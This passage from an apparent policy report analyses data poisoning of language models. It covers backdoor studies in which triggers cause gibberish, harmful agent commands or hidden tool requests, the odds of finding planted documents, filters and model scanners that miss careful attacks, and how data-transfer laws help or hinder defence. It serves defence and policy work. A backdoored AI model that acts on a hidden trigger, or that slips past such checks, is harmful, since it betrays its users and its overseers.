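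Researchers still tended to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 10 million documents in the hypothetical corpus of 10 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data.

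The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned an existing model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

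The result may not carry over to frontier models. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than ten trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times as much as any model in the study. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and Anthropic cautions that more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may follow a different pattern. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about backdoors that steal data. The team also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly faded as the model was trained on more clean text.

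### Later training and larger models

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later clean training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then trained each model on clean data to be an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run a harmful command, survived the clean training and was strongest in the largest model. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal it, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

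The same team also planted only 250 documents in five runs, and the backdoor had no effect in any of them. With 2,500, it worked rarely, if at all. So the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and a more complex one seems to need many more. *SilentCall* (2026) reports similar evidence from the later stage of training. In 161 runs on one model, researchers tried to teach an agent to make hidden requests to outside tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

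Some other poison survives clean instruction training less well in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The raw models picked up the preference at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After clean instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Instruction training may weaken a general opinion more than a hidden trigger because ordinary conversations touch on the opinion but rarely include the trigger. Nobody has tested that explanation, and both sets of models were far smaller than frontier models.

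Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's general quality falls as the corrupted share of its training text rises. A saboteur who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs a lot of bad data, which is much easier to find than the few hundred documents needed for a backdoor.

### The odds of finding planted documents

Suppose somebody has planted 250 documents in the invented corpus of 10 billion, which is one in 40 million. An inspector draws 4,000 documents at random, the minimum that China's rules require people to check by hand. The chance that the sample contains a planted document is about 4,000 × 250 ÷ 10 billion, or 0.01%.

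For larger samples, the chance of drawing at least one planted document is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the fraction of the corpus in the sample and k is the number of planted documents. With k = 250, a 95% chance requires sampling about 1.2% of the corpus, or 119 million documents. A single reader checking one document per second would need almost four years.

The answer changes enormously with the number of planted documents.

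| Planted documents | Chance that a sample of 4,000 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.01% | 119 million |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 12 million |
| 500,000 | 18% | 60,000 |
| 10 million | 98% | 3,000 |

The third row is roughly the number of documents that Hu and colleagues planted at their 0.1% rate. The last row is 0.1% of the invented corpus. A random sample of a few thousand documents is nearly enough to expose the attack if the attacker's documents must make up a fixed share of the data, but nobody can find the attack by reading a sample if a fixed number of documents is enough. Regulators would therefore learn from larger experiments whether sampling rules are worth having.

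An authority that can see only part of the corpus must sample a larger share of what it sees. Suppose it has access to 2 billion documents, a fifth of the total, and 50 of the 250 planted documents are among them. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, it must sample 5.8% of its part, or 116 million documents. That is almost as many as an inspector of the whole corpus would need, but it covers only a fifth of the corpus. If five authorities each had access to a different fifth and pooled their results, each would need to sample only 1.2% of its part. An authority will find nothing, however much it reads, if the attacker planted no documents in the part it can see.

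China's rules also require software to check at least 10% of the corpus, far more than people can read. A random tenth would have less than a one in a hundred billion chance of missing all 250 planted documents. But the software looks for illegal or harmful content, and a planted document need not contain any, so it could scan 25 of them and pass them all.

Recognising planted documents matters more than reading quickly, as two further calculations show. If a checker recognises only one planted document in ten, the sample must be ten times as large, about 12% of the corpus. If a filter recognises every planted document but also flags one clean document in a thousand, it will flag about 10 million documents. Only one in 40,000 of those will be poisoned, so someone must still check the flagged documents to find the poisoned ones.

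### Defences before training

A fingerprint taken when a document is collected shows whether anyone has changed it since. This protects licensed archives, which pass through several companies, and chats that a labelling firm has handled. To check, the developer needs the supplier's own fingerprint, which comes from abroad for a French archive or a batch of labels from Chengdu. A fingerprint doesn't reveal whether someone poisoned a web page before the crawler collected it.

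Source filtering deals with that case by trusting some pages less than others. Graf and colleagues checked about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. If the same share of the 8 billion crawled pages in the invented corpus had comments, about 270 million would contain text from people other than the site's owner. The researchers then simulated extraction and filtering, and estimated that planted comments could reach a training set through 0.13% of crawled pages.

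They suggest three remedies:

- Treat comments separately from the main text of a page, either by removing them or by filtering them more strictly.
- Give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.
- Compare copies of a page from different dates, and be suspicious when new comments have appeared.

The last remedy needs old copies of pages. A public archive may hold them, but a foreign website's own moderation logs would show more, such as whether one account posted the same message on 400 sites. No data flow rule gives a developer or an inspector access to those logs. A developer should also have staff who know the language of the pages. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker can more easily produce a large share of the web pages in a language that has few of them, and that a Californian developer is least likely to employ people who would notice an attack in such a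 language.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that strict filtering can remove minority dialects and specialised technical writing. A developer that dropped every page with comments would lose most forums, including many where programmers help each other.

Duplicate and anomaly detection catches attackers who repeat themselves or use strange text, but it does much worse against careful ones. Hu and colleagues point out that poisoned text can read like ordinary prose, which gives such filters little to match. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on poisoned fine-tuning examples, in which most of the set-ups caught none. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a fine-tuning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, and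 recommends combining provenance records, audits of whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

Filters that compare documents with one another do better than filters that check each one alone, because an attacker's documents have to pull the model in the same direction. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this idea to collections of captioned images. Its filter suppressed many kinds of attack across 19 configurations and kept more clean data than some rival methods. But it also removed harmless items from clean collections, and an attacker who knows how it works can adapt.

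Such a filter works best on the whole corpus at once, but data localisation laws can keep parts of the corpus in different countries. Testing the parts separately can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples showed the hidden behaviour up to 59% of the time, while a model trained on the poisoned examples alone never showed it. An authority that held only the poisoned part could train a test model on it, see nothing unusual and wrongly declare the data safe.

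### Defences after training

A defender can also test the finished model, which requires no access to the corpus. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this purpose. It relies on three habits of backdoored models:

- The model fixes on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answers become much less varied.
- It tends to reveal fragments of the poisoned text it learned from, sometimes including the trigger.
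- Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too, so a searcher does not have to guess it exactly.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had at most 14 billion weights. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft expects it to have more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a case in which only one of 512 outputs sampled by Microsoft's method was related to the backdoor. The paper's alternative method finds phrases close to the trigger without activating the backdoor.

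The scanner needs the model's weights. Anyone can run it on a model with public weights, such as DeepSeek's, wherever the training data is. For a closed model, an inspector has to visit the developer or persuade it to run the scan. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors whose effects almost never appeared until ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened them. A developer that trains a model in California and continues training it in another country should therefore test it again after the last stage.

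If a test or an accident reveals a backdoor, the next step is to find the documents that caused it. One method in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of models that complete computer code, groups the training files by their estimated influence on the bad behaviour, then discards unrelated groups until only the responsible files remain. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests several ways of ranking training examples by how much they contributed to a behaviour. The researchers had to build datasets with known poison because poisoned documents aren't labelled in real corpora. Searching 10 billion documents would be a far larger task.

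If the Microsoft scanner recovers a fragment of the poisoned text, the developer can search the corpus directly for that fragment. After finding one poisoned document, the developer can use provenance records to find the others. If the document came from a comment on a Brazilian gardening forum in March 2025, for example, the developer would next check everything else from that account, that forum and that week. The forum's records would be in Brazil, and the account may have been active on sites in ten other countries.

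Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect the dataset and the model. That advantage lasts only while the defender has the data. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a preliminary note from the research organisation Forethought, calls for developers to keep tamper-proof records of all their training data and to audit the finished model. Its author worries mainly about insiders and foreign states giving a future model a secret loyalty, and suspects that leading developers currently rely only on audits of the finished model.

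Tracking would catch an employee who slipped in an undeclared batch of documents, but not a poisoned forum comment, which the developer's log would record as an ordinary page. Developers therefore need both tracking and audits, though tracking is the part they must set up before training.

### Legal duties that mention poisoning or integrity

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names data poisoning, but it covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, rather than frontier models themselves. It requires these systems to have measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate their training data. These duties do not yet apply. When they do, they will bind the company that supplies the system, which may have built it on another company's frontier model and have no access to that model's training data.

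The Act's duties on frontier models are less specific. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A regulator could argue that this includes the training data, since anyone who can alter the data can alter the model. A developer could reply that the duty covers only an existing model and its infrastructure, and that a training corpus is neither. The regulator has a better argument under the same article's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, because a backdoor in a model that millions of people use is plausibly such a risk, however it got there.

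The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to what a defender needs. Its safety and security chapter includes checks of training data for signs of tampering among its measures against insiders. A developer could meet this commitment by comparing its corpus with fingerprints taken on the day the data was collected. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act.

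The GDPR protects the integrity of personal data. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, including the continuing integrity of the systems that process the data, and regular testing of the security measures. Unauthorised alteration of the data counts as a personal data breach. So if a contractor rewrote 500 users' chats to plant a backdoor, the developer would have to tell its supervisory authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the change was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This is the strongest reporting duty available, and it applies wherever the contractor is, provided the GDPR binds the developer.

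The duty under the breach rules has two gaps. It depends on somebody altering personal data, so it would not apply if the contractor inserted 500 invented chats about no real person. It also concerns failures of the developer's own security, which excludes the main route for poison, where a stranger posts a poisoned comment on a public website without breaking into anything the developer runs.

None of these laws sets a test for poisoning like the one China's rules set for illegal content. Such a test would be hard to write while filters miss most careful attacks. A duty to keep fingerprints and source records would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether they exist.

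### Each cross-border regime, judged on poisoning alone

If an attacker spread 250 documents evenly across the invented corpus, about 200 would be crawled pages, 25 licensed documents, 15 user documents, 9 model outputs and 1 a contractor's work. About 11 would be among the 455 million documents that count as exported from the EU. A European authority with access only to those 455 million would have to examine 24% of them, or 108 million, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 11.

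The table shows how many of the 250 each regime could reach at best, under the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of provenance records.

| Regime | Planted documents within reach | What it offers against poisoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU adequacy decisions | About 11 | Only the destination country's general security law | No help |
| Standard contractual clauses | About 11 | The recipient must guard against alteration and report breaches | Some help after export; none if the archive arrived poisoned |
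| Binding corporate rules | About 5 | Internal audits of a group's data handling | Weak |
| Chinese export screening | Only those leaving China | The exporter must consider tampering during and after export | Weak, because officials do not read the documents |
| Data localisation laws | About 2 | An original copy to compare with the training copy | Useful for those documents, if the local authority is honest |
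| US rule on bulk sensitive data | At most 40 | Limits on who in six countries' orbit can edit the data | Some help against those countries; none for data bought from them |
| Global CBPR certification | At most 15 | Contractors must protect data against modification | Weak |
| DFFT and the OECD declaration | None | A forum where governments could agree to share warnings | No help so far |
| Trade agreements | None | Some protection for sending fingerprints and source records abroad | Mixed, since they may obstruct demands for the filters' code |

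Of the European instruments, the standard contractual clauses protect best against poisoning because they require the recipient to guard data against alteration, but that duty does not help if the data was corrupted before it was sent. If someone had tampered with a publisher's archive a year before the transfer, the publisher and its customer could both follow the contract perfectly and the customer would still receive poisoned data.

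The American rule could have been the most useful, since it was written with hostile states in mind. But it covers only data leaving the country, so it does nothing about documents that the same states could have written and sold to American developers.

The assumption that the 250 documents are spread evenly favours all nine regimes, because a sensible attacker would put them all on the web. Posting a comment there is free, web pages probably have no exporter under the GDPR, and the American rule excludes them as public data. The number of documents within reach of the rules would then be zero in almost every row.

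### Does localisation protect a corpus?

Governments sometimes defend localisation as protection against foreign interference, arguing that foreigners cannot tamper with data that never leaves the country. This argument has some force for stored data, because fewer foreign staff handle the documents, no foreign data centre holds a copy, and local police can investigate any tampering.

Suppose Vietnam required an AI developer to collect, clean and store its whole corpus in Vietnam. Someone in another country posts a comment on a Vietnamese recipe blog. The developer's crawler in Hanoi copies the page, the filters pass it, and the developer stores it in a Vietnamese data centre. The developer has obeyed the law, but the corpus now contains whatever the commenter wrote. The law controls where the copy is kept and has no effect on who wrote the original. Crawled pages make up 80% of the hypothetical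 corpus, and anyone in the world can write one.

User data is a little safer, because a chat service can require a local phone number. An attacker can still rent numbers or recruit local people, and chatbot companies want as many users as possible. The case for localisation is strongest for contractors, who supply 0.5% of the documents, because a developer can check the identity of people it employs at home more easily than that of a subcontractor's staff abroad.

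When localisation does protect data, fingerprinting the documents before export is cheaper and often works as well. But localisation prevents some tampering that fingerprints would only detect afterwards. This matters if nobody checks the fingerprints until the model is in use.

This gain is small, and strict localisation weakens most of the defences that work best on a whole corpus, such as comparing documents with one another and tracing a backdoor to its source. It would also shield a state that wanted to plant documents itself.

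Governments could avoid much of this damage without giving up localisation. Defenders in other countries need document fingerprints, source addresses, collection dates and, once somebody finds a backdoor, the suspicious phrase to search for. They seldom need the documents themselves. Most of these records would contain nothing private, and a localisation law could exempt them in one sentence.
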